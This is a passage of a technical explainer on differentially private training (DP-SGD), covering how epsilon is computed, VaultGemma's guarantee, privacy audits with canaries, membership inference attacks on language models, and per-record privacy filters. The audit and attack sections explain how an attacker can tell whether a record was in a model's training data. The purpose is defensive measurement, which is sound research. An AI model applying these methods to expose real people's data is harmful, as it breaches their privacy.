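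The reported epsilon for the same training run can vary considerably with the method of calculation. For the last row of the table, Abadi and colleagues' own method, the moments accountant, gave an $\varepsilon$ of 1.25 at a $\delta$ of 0.00001, while the central-limit formula gives about 0.94. Even for a single release, a simple formula can require more noise than necessary. The textbook rule for Gaussian noise, which *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) reproduces, requires a standard deviation of 4.8 times the sensitivity for an $\varepsilon$ of 1 and a $\delta$ of 0.00001, but the exact trade-off curve shows that 3.7 times is enough.

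Those two methods overestimate the privacy loss, but the central-limit formula can underestimate it. For example, Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, entirely with DP-SGD. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* that training took 100,000 steps, with a $\sigma$ of 0.614 and an expected batch of 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens. If the 13 trillion tokens of training data made up about 12.7 billion sequences, the formula gives a $\mu$ of about 0.05 and an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.3, but Google reports a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 2.0$ at the same $\delta$.

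The formula fails here because each sequence entered only about four batches. In each of those steps, there was a tiny chance that the noise would point strongly along the sequence's gradient and give an attacker strong evidence from that step alone. The central limit theorem describes the combined effect of many weak clues and barely accounts for such rare events. They matter for VaultGemma because its $\delta$ is only about one in nine billion.

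Trainers therefore prefer numerical accountants, programs that calculate the whole distribution of the log evidence from one step on a fine grid and then combine $T$ copies of it. If the program rounds pessimistically, the resulting epsilon is a true upper bound and usually close to the best possible one. Google used such a program, from its own public library, for VaultGemma.

### An attacker who sees every step

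All these calculations treat the noisy gradient from every step as published. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard bounds cover attacks that use every intermediate model. Such attacks are realistic for the server in federated learning, but outsiders have far less to work with when a company releases only its final model. Theorists have proved much stronger guarantees for some settings in which the intermediate steps stay secret, but the standard calculation does not account for that secrecy.

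The attacker in the calculation also knows all the other records. After each step, the attacker can multiply the update by $b$, subtract the clipped gradients of everyone else in the batch, and measure what remains along the direction of the target's gradient. This gives one number per step. In units of the noise's standard deviation, the number follows a standard normal distribution if the target was not in the batch, and is higher by $1/\sigma$ on average if the target was in the batch and its gradient had the full length $C$. Many records have shorter gradients and are harder to detect.

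The fall in $\mu$ from 100 to 1.3 depends entirely on this attacker not knowing which batches the target would have joined. A federated server that chooses which phones take part in each round has that information, even if it receives only noisy sums. If a phone takes part in 100 of 10,000 rounds and $\sigma$ is 1, then $\mu$ against that server is $\sqrt{100}=10$ rather than 1.3.

### How little noise is too little

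Most training systems shuffle the dataset, cut it into batches of equal size and use each batch once. Sampling each batch independently would require reading random records, which is slow for a very large dataset, and would produce batches of varying size, which are awkward to process. Ertan and van Dijk (2026) point out in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* that most implementations shuffle but report the epsilon for independent sampling. Earlier work had shown that the guarantee for shuffling can be weaker, so the reported epsilon may be too low.

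In January 2026 Ertan and van Dijk proved a lower limit on the noise that shuffled training needs. In one pass over the data with $M$ batches, the attacker described above ends up with $M$ numbers. If the target was in the dataset, exactly one of them is higher by $1/\sigma$. The attacker can simply look at the largest number and answer "in" if it is above some threshold. The largest of $M$ standard normal numbers is usually a little below $\sqrt{2\ln M}$, so a shift bigger than that tends to stand out. The theorem therefore gives two possibilities. Either

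$$\sigma\ge\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\ln M}},$$

or some test has false positive and false negative rates that add up to no more than about

$$\frac12+\frac{1}{2\sqrt{4\pi\ln M}} .$$

Guessing would give a total of 1.

ImageNet has about 1.3 million photographs, or roughly 5,000 batches of 256, so $\sigma$ must be at least 0.24. At that minimum, an attacker using a threshold of 4.13 detects about 54% of members, with a false positive rate of about 9%. More data lowers the minimum only slightly, to 0.17 for a collection of 5.8 billion captioned images. Independent sampling has the same minimum, although the leak below it may be smaller because a record has about a 37% chance of never entering a batch during the pass.

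Ertan and van Dijk then measured how much this minimum noise reduces accuracy. They trained a standard image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with batches of 128. A $\sigma$ of 0.29, the minimum for that setting, cut accuracy after ten passes from 80.1% to 40.4%. The gap remained after 25 passes, when accuracy was 82.2% without noise and 43.4% with it. The accuracy of a text classifier for news articles fell much less, from 91.4% to 82.6%.

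The theorem is solid, but the experiments don't show that private training must be this inaccurate. The researchers tuned most of the settings for training without noise and weren't trying to maximize accuracy. The batches were also small. With batches of 12,500 instead of 128, there would be four batches per pass instead of 390, and the minimum $\sigma$ would rise from 0.29 to 0.60. But the noise in the average gradient would be nearly 50 times smaller, because the trainer divides it by a batch size almost 100 times as large. The drawback would be far fewer updates per pass. VaultGemma's training used the same tradeoff on a larger scale, with a $\sigma$ nearly three times the minimum for its number of batches per pass.

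### The price in accuracy

Private training has improved since 2016, but it is still much less accurate than ordinary training when the model learns only from the protected data. Abadi and colleagues reached an accuracy of 67% on CIFAR-10 with an $\varepsilon$ of 2 and 73% with an $\varepsilon$ of 8, compared with 80% for their baseline without privacy. Modi and colleagues cite results from 2021 and 2022 of about 60% for an $\varepsilon$ of about 1 and just over 80% for an $\varepsilon$ of about 8, while the best classifiers without privacy now exceed 99%. An $\varepsilon$ of 8 gives very little protection on paper, so on this benchmark a trainer has to choose between a strong formal guarantee and a reasonably accurate classifier.

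The size of language models is a further problem, because DP-SGD adds a little noise to every parameter and the length of the whole noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For VaultGemma's billion parameters, the noise vector in one step was about 19,000 times as long as the longest gradient a single sequence could contribute. Google compensated with batches of more than half a million sequences, processed on 2,048 chips. It also shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens so that it could process more of them.

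VaultGemma's scores are closest to those of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three standard tests.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion, no privacy | GPT-2, 1.5 billion, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
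| TriviaQA, factual questions | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. A newer comparison, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), gives a smaller gap. It scores the models by how much of what they write is factually correct. On questions about AI, VaultGemma averaged 43% and Gemma 3 averaged 52%. On science, they averaged 40% and 50%.

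Privacy explains only part of each gap, since Gemma 3 is a later model with a different training recipe, while VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's training data. The gap is especially large on TriviaQA, as one would expect from the guarantee, because some facts appear in only a few documents and DP-SGD limits what a model can learn from any one sequence, whether or not it contains private information.

It takes less compute to train the model on web data without differential privacy and use DP-SGD only for a final round of training on sensitive records. Sinha and colleagues object that the guarantee then covers only those records. The web data may also contain personal information, some of which the model may have memorised before the private training began. This is a good objection to calling the whole model private, but not to the method itself. The narrower guarantee may be enough for a hospital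 that only needs to protect its own patients.

### What VaultGemma protects

VaultGemma has an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2.0 and a $\delta$ of at most $1.1\times10^{-10}$ for one sequence of 1,024 tokens. An attacker who thought there was a 1% chance that a particular sequence was in the training data could raise that estimate to at most about 7%, except in the extremely rare cases that $\delta$ allows.

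The guarantee applies to a single sequence, rather than to a document or a person. Google packed short documents together and split long ones across several sequences. It also included some documents in the training mixture up to seven times, and each copy counts separately under the guarantee. If a secret appears in seven sequences, the simple rule for groups gives a $\delta$ of about 0.00002 and an $\varepsilon$ of 14, which allows the attacker's odds to grow by a factor of 1.2 million. A more careful calculation might give a better figure, but somebody whose address appears on hundreds of web pages would still get almost no protection from the formal guarantee.

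The model may reveal much less than this in practice. Sinha and colleagues prompted VaultGemma with the first 50 tokens of about a million passages from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no exact or approximate copies, whereas every earlier Gemma model trained without privacy had reproduced some passages. This is encouraging evidence against word-for-word copying, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could detect that a passage was in the data, which is usually easier than getting the model to reproduce it.

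### Dividing by the number of records

The standard accounting covers the noisy sum of the clipped gradients. The trainer then divides that sum, which is harmless if the divisor is a fixed public number. But many programs divide by a number that depends on the dataset. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang et al., May 2026) showed that the usual guarantee can then be wrong. Other researchers had already noticed the problem but had not analysed it fully.

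Suppose the program divides by the expected batch size, the number of records $N$ times the sampling rate $q$. If neighbouring datasets differ by adding one record, the program divides by $Nq$ for one and by $(N+1)q$ for the other. The noise in every entry is then smaller by a fraction $1/(N+1)$ in the second case. The attacker knows $\sigma$, $C$ and $q$, so they can tell which number the program used by measuring how widely the entries scatter.

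One entry says almost nothing about the size of the noise, but a gradient has many. With $d$ entries, an attacker can estimate the standard deviation of the noise to within a fraction of about $1/\sqrt{2d}$. The two datasets therefore differ by roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt{2d}}{N+1}$$

standard errors in a single step. The usual guarantee doesn't depend on $d$ at all, because the accounting looks only along the direction of the target's gradient. Here the attacker uses all the other directions, and adding more noise doesn't help, since the noise itself carries the signal.

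Wang and colleagues tested four published methods that rely on DP-SGD, two for training classifiers and two for generating synthetic images. They ran a single training step 10,000 times on datasets of four and five real images, with a $\sigma$ of 10, and tried to work out from the result which dataset the program had used. All four methods leaked more than their stated guarantees allowed. For the three methods that use Opacus, Meta's open-source library for DP-SGD, Wang and colleagues rebuilt the training step with a version of Opacus that matched the description in each paper, because the original code divided differently.

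The result isn't surprising for such small datasets, because with four or five records and 26,010 parameters the formula gives a separation of about 45 standard errors. For 60,000 images and the largest model, with about 1.5 million parameters, it gives only 0.03 in one step. That is far more than the stated guarantee allows at this high noise level, but it would help a real attacker very little. For a dataset and model as large as VaultGemma's, the separation would be about 0.000004 per step, and negligible even after 100,000 steps. The audit was too slow to run on large datasets, so Wang and colleagues calculated curves for them. These curves show that the provable guarantee is weaker, but they don't measure a leak. Wang and colleagues did prove that the usual guarantee fails when every record is in every batch.

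The last versions of Opacus before 0.14 divided by the actual number of records in each batch, and versions 0.14 and 0.15 divided by the expected number. Versions 1.0 to 1.5.4 round the expected number down to a whole number, so adding one record leaves the divisor unchanged for most datasets but changes it much more for a few than it would without rounding. Suppose $q$ is 0.005. The divisor is 700 for both 140,198 and 140,199 records, so the usual guarantee is correct for that pair. Adding one more record raises the divisor to 701, which shrinks all the noise by about 0.14%, 200 times as much as it would without rounding.

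An attacker could detect that jump in a model with 1.5 million parameters. The records' gradients can occupy at most 140,200 directions, so more than 1.3 million directions contain only noise. Measuring the noise in those directions separates the two datasets by about 2.3 standard errors in a single step, and each further step adds evidence. At this sampling rate, only about one dataset size in 200 lies at such a jump, so most users of the library will never be near one. The guarantee still fails, because it must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets.

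A user had reported a related leak in Opacus's public bug tracker in 2023. On small datasets, an audit found an epsilon of about 2.5 where the library reported about 1.2. On large ones, the reported value seemed accurate. Wang and colleagues' calculation shows that it can still be inaccurate for a large dataset if the dataset's size lies at a jump.

In all these cases, the size of the dataset leaks. An attacker who knows all the other records can tell from the size whether the target's record is included. An outsider without that knowledge may learn that a hospital trained on 140,200 patients without learning who any of them were. Researchers often publish the size of their datasets anyway.

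There are two remedies. The first is to divide by a number fixed in advance, or to skip the division and adjust the step size instead, which recent versions of Opacus allow. The second is to treat the dataset's size as public. VaultGemma's guarantee does this by comparing the real dataset with one in which a blank entry with a gradient of zero replaces one sequence. Both datasets have the same size, so dividing by it reveals nothing about which one Google used.

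## How close attacks come to the bound

An accountant program gives an upper bound on the true epsilon, and a privacy audit gives a lower bound. The auditor attacks the mechanism many times, counts how often the attack succeeds and calculates the smallest epsilon that would allow that success rate. Wang and colleagues used this method to show that dividing by the number of records can break the stated guarantee. Researchers call an audit tight if its lower bound nearly reaches the proven upper bound.

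### From attack rates to epsilon

To audit DP-SGD, an auditor typically trains many models, half of them with one extra record, the canary. For each model, the attacker computes a score, such as the loss on the canary, and answers "in" if the score crosses a threshold. The guarantee limits the true positive rate (TPR) to $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false positive rate (FPR), plus $\delta$. Rearranging gives

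$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}} .$$

An attack that detects the canary 50% of the time with a 1% false positive rate therefore shows that epsilon is at least $\ln 50$, or about 3.9, if $\delta$ is negligible.

The auditor only has estimates of these rates. If an attack produces no false positives in 1,000 trials, the formula gives an infinite epsilon, but an attack with a true false positive rate of 0.3% would also produce none about 5% of the time. The auditor can therefore claim only that the rate is below 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Even if the attack also detected the canary in all 1,000 models that contained it, the audit could not certify an epsilon above $\ln(0.997/0.003)$, or about 5.8. *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) puts this ceiling at 5.6, using a slightly more cautious interval. The ceiling rises only with the logarithm of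 the number of trials, so certifying an epsilon of 8 would take about 9,000 trials with the canary and 9,000 without, all free of errors, which would be too expensive for a large model.

Sampling error matters even more for weak attacks. In one of Nasr and colleagues' 2021 experiments, the attack detected 1.7% of members with 0.2% false positives. Those rates alone suggest an epsilon of 2.1, but the lower bound was only 0.31 after allowing for sampling error in 1,000 trials. Modi and colleagues calculate that 11 detections and one false positive, which suggest an epsilon of 2.4, give no lower bound above zero for almost any realistic number of trials.

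Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, found a way to need far fewer trials. If the auditor knows that the mechanism has a Gaussian trade-off curve, a single pair of error rates determines $\mu$:

$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\text{FPR})-\Phi^{-1}(\text{FNR}) ,$$

where FNR is the false negative rate. The attack with 50% detection and 1% false positives gives a $\mu$ of 2.33. At a $\delta$ of 0.00001, that corresponds to an epsilon of about 12 instead of 3.9. The difference is so large because epsilon depends on rare outputs that the attack may never have produced, and the auditor infers their probabilities from the assumed curve. In a test with a worst-case dataset, the direct formula needed 100 million observations to reach the proven epsilon, while this method needed about 1,000.

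The assumption holds exactly when the canary is in every batch and the attacker sees every noisy sum, but it can fail otherwise. In one of Modi and colleagues' counterexamples, a record enters the batch with probability one half and the noise is as large as the record's contribution. An auditor who applied the formula above would get a $\mu$ of 0.44 at a false positive rate of 50%, 0.63 at 5% and 0.75 at 0.1%. No single $\mu$ describes the mechanism, so extrapolating from one point can give the wrong epsilon. The same problem can arise when the attacker sees only the final result of several steps.

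Auditors also tend to use the same models to choose the threshold that gives the highest lower bound and to calculate that bound, which favours thresholds that do well by chance. Nasr and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that this practice was "technically not valid" but had become common. When Modi and colleagues set some models aside for choosing the threshold, the lower bounds often shrank by a factor of 3 to 10.

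### Inserting gradients

The most powerful attacker in the 2021 paper could choose the whole dataset, insert a gradient of their own and see every step. This attacker labelled each training example with whatever the untrained model already predicted, so the examples produced almost no gradient. The attacker also set the step size to zero, which the proof allows, so the model never changed. Only the noise hid the inserted gradient. With a proven epsilon of 4, the audit gave a lower bound of 3.6. But on ordinary photographs, the method gave a lower bound below 1 for a proven epsilon of 8.

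Two years later, Nasr and colleagues obtained nearly tight results on ordinary data. Their canary was a gradient with the full clipping length $C$ in one entry and zeros everywhere else. When the model is large, the other examples' gradients contribute little to any one entry, so the added noise was again almost the only thing hiding the canary. Each training step gave the auditor another observation, so two training runs were enough. The table gives the lower bounds for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

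| Proven epsilon | Direct formula | Using the mechanism's own trade-off curve | The same, with a Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 3.40 | 3.73 |
| 8 | 3.63 | 5.80 | 7.09 |
| 16 | 5.25 | 11.14 | 13.95 |

Most of the improvement comes from using the right curve. The Bayesian interval brings the results even closer to the bound, but Nasr and colleagues note that it quantifies uncertainty differently and may not be a strict lower bound.

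These audits measured the leak in individual steps, then calculated the total with the same composition rules that produce the upper limit. They confirm that a step can leak as much as the theory allows, but they don't independently test a whole training run. Dong and colleagues' analysis of Gaussian noise predicts the same result. Against an attacker who can insert gradients and see every step, such as a federated server, a much smaller epsilon therefore requires more noise or a different algorithm rather than a better privacy accountant.

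Tight audits are also good at finding programming errors, because a lower bound above the proven limit means that something is wrong. Nasr and colleagues tested this by introducing three errors into a program with a claimed epsilon of 1.27. When the program clipped the average gradient instead of each example's gradient, the audit showed that epsilon was above 35. The audit also detected noise that was slightly too weak, which raised the true epsilon to 1.57, and noise generated from only 100 possible random seeds. An official example of DP-SGD for Google's JAX library had contained an error similar to this last one. An audit of single steps can still miss errors in how the program selects its batches.

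### Planting an example

Most people who contribute to a training set can choose their data but not their gradients. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues also tested an attacker who could only plant images, although this attacker still saw every training step. They adjusted each planted image, or canary, until its gradient pointed in a different direction from the average gradient of ordinary images. With one network design, the audit's lower bound nearly matched the proven epsilon for values below 10, but with a simpler design it fell well short. They used only the first 250 of 2,500 steps, because the lower bound was higher for those steps than for the whole run. One likely reason is that a model produces only a small gradient for a canary it has already learned.

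The lower bound fell much further when the attacker saw only the final model. The team trained 1,000 models with a blank or mislabelled image and 1,000 without it, all with a proven epsilon of 8. The highest lower bound was about 1.6, and for a dataset of random images it was zero. When they clipped the gradients but added no noise, the lower bound was between 23 and 41, depending on the clipping length, out of a maximum of 44 that this audit could have shown. Almost all the protection in these experiments therefore came from the noise.

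Later audits narrowed the gap for attackers who see only the final model. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) did so by choosing the model's initial parameters to make the canary easy to detect. DP-SGD's guarantee is proven for any initial parameters, including ones no honest trainer would use. Modi and colleagues list this as one of several settings where audits have come within about 30% of the proven epsilon. They add that these audits all chose their thresholds on the same models they evaluated and assumed a Gaussian curve, so the true lower bounds may be weaker. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) concludes that audits of simple mechanisms can be both efficient and tight, but that audits of DP-SGD are still far from being both, even with a strong attacker.

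### Estimating the leak from a final model

The gap for the final model may be real, or auditors may not have found the right attack yet. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (Steinke, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) addresses this question by calculating what the final model would reveal if the loss were linear, meaning that each example's gradient stayed the same throughout training.

In that case, the final model is simply the initial model minus the sum of all the gradients and all the noise, multiplied by the step size. Along the direction of the canary's gradient, the attacker gets a single number. In units of the clipping length, it equals the number of batches that contained the canary, plus noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps. If each batch contains the canary with probability $q$, this separates members from non-members by roughly

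$$\mu\approx\frac{qT}{\sigma\sqrt T}=\frac{q\sqrt T}{\sigma} .$$

With 10,000 steps, a $\sigma$ of 1 and a sampling rate of 1%, the canary enters about 100 batches and the noise summed over all steps has a standard deviation of 100, so $\mu$ is about 1. An attacker who sees every step could reach a $\mu$ of 1.3 by giving extra weight to the few steps whose output looks most like the canary. An attacker who sees only the final model can't do this, because the model contains only the total.

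The difference can be much larger with small batches. Steinke and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers and fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 on conversations. They compared the standard epsilon, which is calculated for an attacker who sees every training step, with their linear approximation and with audits of the final models. For the language model, they built canaries from tokens that never occur in the conversations.

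| Model | Batch size | Standard epsilon | Linear approximation | Audited epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 4,096 | 8 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

The models performed about equally well at every batch size. The standard epsilon rose steeply as the batches became smaller, but the results of the approximation and the audit changed little. If the approximation is roughly right, a company that keeps its intermediate models secret has less need for the very large batches that experts usually recommend.

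The audits reached at most about a third of the approximate epsilon. The approximation may be too pessimistic, or better attacks may be possible. In a simplified experiment, where every gradient except the canary's was zero and the team could run 100,000 trials of each kind, the audit came close to the approximation except when there were very few steps. The approximation therefore reflects real leakage in that artificial setting, but on real data the other examples seem to make the canary harder to detect.

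Steinke and colleagues constructed cases where the linear approximation is too low, so it is not a guarantee. Some involve a regulariser, a term in the loss that depends only on the model's parameters. With a regulariser that halves the parameters at every step, the true epsilon after three steps was at least 2.274, while the approximation gave 2.222. In the many other settings of this kind that they tried, the approximation was never more than about 3% too low.

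Other counterexamples are more serious. A strange regulariser can move each parameter's value into the next parameter at every step and multiply it by a large number. The final model then contains a noisy record of every earlier step, and later noise is too small to obscure it. An attacker who has only this model knows as much as one who watched the whole training run, so the full standard epsilon applies. Steinke and colleagues achieved the same effect with malicious training examples instead of a regulariser.

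An ordinary training run is unlikely to store its own history like this, but the examples show that keeping the intermediate steps secret does not always improve the guarantee. Theorists have proved stronger guarantees for secret steps only for certain well-behaved losses, which exclude those of neural networks. With these well-behaved losses, the leak stops growing after enough steps, even though the standard epsilon keeps rising.

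### A filter that brings audits near zero

In August 2026 Modi and colleagues proposed improving the audited epsilon in its own right, alongside the proven one. Their method removes the most unusual training examples during DP-SGD. After each pass through the data, it scores every example, usually by the largest entry of the example's gradient, and drops the five highest-scoring examples in each class. Over 100 passes, this removes 10% of CIFAR-10.

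Removing data in this way could easily break a privacy proof, because the presence of one record might change which others the program removes. The filter keeps the proof valid by calculating each score from only the example and the current model, which is already private. Suppose two datasets are identical except that one has an extra record, and the program removes the $k$ highest-scoring records from each. If the extra record isn't among the $k$ highest, both datasets lose the same records. If it is, the larger dataset loses the extra record and keeps one that the smaller dataset loses. Either way, the remaining datasets differ by exactly one record. The guarantee for the next step covers every such pair, so the proven epsilon stays the same.

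For each audit, Modi and colleagues trained 200 models with a canary image and 200 without it. The proven epsilon was 10, and the attacker saw only the final model. For a blank image added to MNIST, the audited lower bound on epsilon fell from 3.71 to 0. With 1,000 models instead of 400, it fell from 4.01 to 0.09. The table gives the results for three other kinds of canary.

| Canary | MNIST, no filter | MNIST, filter | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, filter |
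|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image altered slightly to fool the model | 3.03 | 0 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Ordinary image with a wrong label | 2.45 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Image built along the direction in which the data varies least | 3.46 | 0 | 2.93 | 0 |

The classifiers usually lost about one percentage point of accuracy or less. The largest loss was on a dataset of customers' purchases, where accuracy fell from 87.7% to 83.1% at an epsilon of 10. The researchers also tried to design an image that would escape the filter. Their best attempts delayed its removal from about the sixth of 100 passes to the seventeenth.

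Modi and colleagues acknowledge two possible explanations for these results. The filtered models may leak much less than the proof allows, which is plausible because a canary that the program drops early has no further direct influence on training. Or the audits may miss leaks that other canaries would reveal. Earlier audits support this second explanation. In 2021 an audit on CIFAR-10 found an epsilon of less than 1 where the proven value was 8, and by 2023 a better audit of the same kind of training had found about 7.

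The near-zero figures also don't show that the filter makes DP-SGD safer, because strict audits of this size usually report zero even without it. Modi and colleagues repeated their main audits without assuming a Gaussian curve, using half the models to choose the threshold and the other half to test it. They certified a leak in only 4 of the 25 unfiltered settings, and never one above 0.4, although the proven epsilon in those settings ranged from 2 to 10. The less strict figures do fall consistently with the filter for most canaries, which is good evidence that it stops these particular attacks.

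Modi and colleagues then tested attackers who could insert gradients directly. One attacker inserted 500 copies of a gradient just small enough to escape the filter. The audited epsilon was 27.26 with and without the filter, which is about the highest value an audit of 400 models can produce, even assuming a Gaussian curve. Another attacker inserted 500 gradients pointing one way and 600 slightly smaller ones pointing the other way, so that the two groups cancelled. The filter removed the larger gradients, leaving nothing to cancel the smaller ones, and the audited epsilon rose from 4.43 to 27.26.

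Neither result contradicts the proven epsilon of 10, because that bound applies to a single record and these attackers added hundreds. The experiments show that a filter can fail to protect a group of records, or even expose it. The second attack required knowledge of the filter's settings. It failed when the attackers planted examples instead of gradients, because they couldn't control how large the examples' gradients would be throughout training.

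A single inserted gradient could probably also escape the filter. The filter catches large entries, but an attacker could spread a gradient of length $C$ evenly over a million entries, making each a thousandth of $C$. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so a server that saw every step could detect this gradient about as easily as one concentrated in a single entry. Any real improvement from the filter is therefore probably limited to attackers who can only plant examples or see only the final model.

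### Attacks on ordinary text

The records in tight audits are very different from those people usually want to protect. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested a strong attack on ordinary web text. They trained more than 4,000 language models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, without differential privacy. Each attack used 128 reference models, trained on random halves of the available texts, to learn how the loss on a text changes when that text is in the training data.

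Attack success here is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. It was between 0.55 and 0.70 when each model had trained once on a dataset of the recommended size. Repeating the training data helped the attacker more than increasing the model's size, which did not consistently make attacks easier. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised attack success from 0.62 to 0.74, and ten passes over the data raised it to 0.80 for a larger model.

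These results are modest for an attacker who can train 128 copies of the model. If every record were equally detectable and the trade-off curve were Gaussian, a score of 0.7 would correspond to a $\mu$ of only 0.74. Attacks on models fine-tuned on a smaller dataset do not seem much stronger. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports scores from 0.57 to 0.72 on one of its benchmarks, where no attack detected more than about 5% of members at a 1% false positive rate.

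An audit that used only such texts would badly underestimate epsilon. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack by Hayes and colleagues most confidently identified as members, 713 were members. Members and non-members were equally common overall, so the attack flagged members about 2.5 times as often as non-members. By the audit formula, that ratio suggests an epsilon of at least 0.9, but the model was trained without noise and so has no finite guarantee.

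The opposite mistake is to treat the result of a tight audit as typical. An audited epsilon of 7 against a proven 8 shows that an attacker who sees every step can nearly attain the bound for a gradient with its full length in one entry. A patient cannot infer from this how easily their own record could be detected, because that also depends on how much the record changes the gradient and how much the other records obscure it.

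## Why leakage differs from one example to another

The standard epsilon for DP-SGD is calculated as if the length of a record's gradient reached the clipping threshold at every step. Many records have much shorter gradients for most of training, so the same noise hides those records better. An individual guarantee accounts for this by bounding what a release reveals about one particular record instead of the most exposed one.

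### The guarantee for one record

A privacy bound for a single record can be defined in two ways, with different assumptions about the other records. *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter* (Feldman and Zrnic, 2020) fixes the record and requires the bound to hold for every dataset that contains it. *Per-instance Differential Privacy* (Wang, 2017) also fixes the rest of the dataset.

| Guarantee | Which record? | Which other records? |
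|---|---|---|
| Standard | any | any |
| Individual | this one | any |
| Per-instance | this one | the ones actually in the dataset |

Both versions still assume an attacker who knows all the other records and uses the best possible test. The standard epsilon is the largest individual value over all possible records.

How much the standard epsilon overstates the leakage about a person depends on the statistic. For a count of diabetics, every diabetic changes the result by 1, so the standard epsilon is right for all of them. For an average income, someone who earns close to the average barely changes the result, so the standard epsilon overstates what the result reveals about them. Wang gives the example of an algorithm with a worst-case epsilon of 10 that might have an epsilon of 0.1 on a well-behaved dataset.

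For one step of DP-SGD, the calculation is simple. Adding a record moves the sum of the gradients by that record's clipped gradient, whatever else is in the batch. Suppose the clipping length is 1 and $\sigma$ is 10, so the noise has a standard deviation of 10. If every record is in every batch, a gradient at the limit gives a $\mu$ of 1/10 = 0.1 per step, and a gradient of length 0.1 gives a $\mu$ of 0.01. Since the squares of the $\mu$ values add up, a record whose clipped gradient has length $\lVert g_t\rVert$ at step $t$ has a total of

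$$\mu=\frac{1}{\sigma C}\sqrt{\lVert g_1\rVert^2+\lVert g_2\rVert^2+\dots+\lVert g_T\rVert^2}.$$

If the lengths stay the same for 10,000 steps, the first record ends up with a $\mu$ of 10 and the second with a $\mu$ of 1. An attacker who accepts 5% false positives could detect the first record almost every time, but the second at most 26% of the time.

Random batches increase the difference slightly when there is little noise. With a $\sigma$ of 1, a sampling rate of 1% and 10,000 steps, the central-limit formula gives a $\mu$ of 1.3 for a gradient at the limit and 0.10 for one a tenth as long.

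Differences in gradient length above the clipping length don't affect leakage. In the hospital model, patient A's gradient was twice as long as patient B's, but with a clipping length of 10 both patients are equally exposed. Patient C's gradient was zero, so no one could tell from the step whether C was in the batch.

### Costs that nobody knows in advance

A trainer cannot know a record's gradient lengths before training because they depend on the model at each step, which depends on the noise added in all the earlier steps. The usual composition rules require the trainer to bound each step's privacy loss in advance, and the only safe bound is the worst case.

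Feldman and Zrnic proved that privacy losses can still be added up during training, provided that the total can never exceed a limit set at the start. They measure privacy loss with Rényi differential privacy, a variant in which the privacy losses of successive steps add up. For Gaussian noise, the privacy loss of a step grows with the square of the gradient's length.

Their method, called an individual privacy filter, leaves a record out of any step that would take it over its budget. In the example with a $\sigma$ of 10 and every record in every batch, a budget equivalent to a $\mu$ of 1 would last 100 steps for a record whose gradient is always at the clipping limit and 10,000 steps for one whose gradient is always a tenth as long. The filter doesn't leak anything extra because, given the same noisy results, removing one person's record never changes which other records it leaves out.

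This filtering method gives everyone the same formal guarantee and lets easy records contribute for longer. *Your Privacy Depends on Others* (Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues, 2026) assesses such filters unfavourably because the model forgets what it learned from records that drop out, and its accuracy falls sharply. The records with the longest gradients drop out first, and these are often the ones the model still has most to learn from.

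A more accurate filter would combine the exact trade-off curves of the steps, as numerical accountants do for ordinary training. In *f-Differential Privacy Filters*, Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026) proved that this can give a false guarantee, even for the noisy random batches of DP-SGD. Suppose the trainer can continue in two ways after the first step, one revealing more at low false positive rates and the other at high ones. Each may stay within the budget on its own, but if the trainer chooses between them based on the first result, the whole process can exceed it. This can't happen with Gaussian differential privacy, because a smaller $\mu$ gives more privacy at every false positive rate. It also can't happen with pure differential privacy, because a filter can just add up the values of $\varepsilon$, as *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) explains.

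### How far individual epsilons spread

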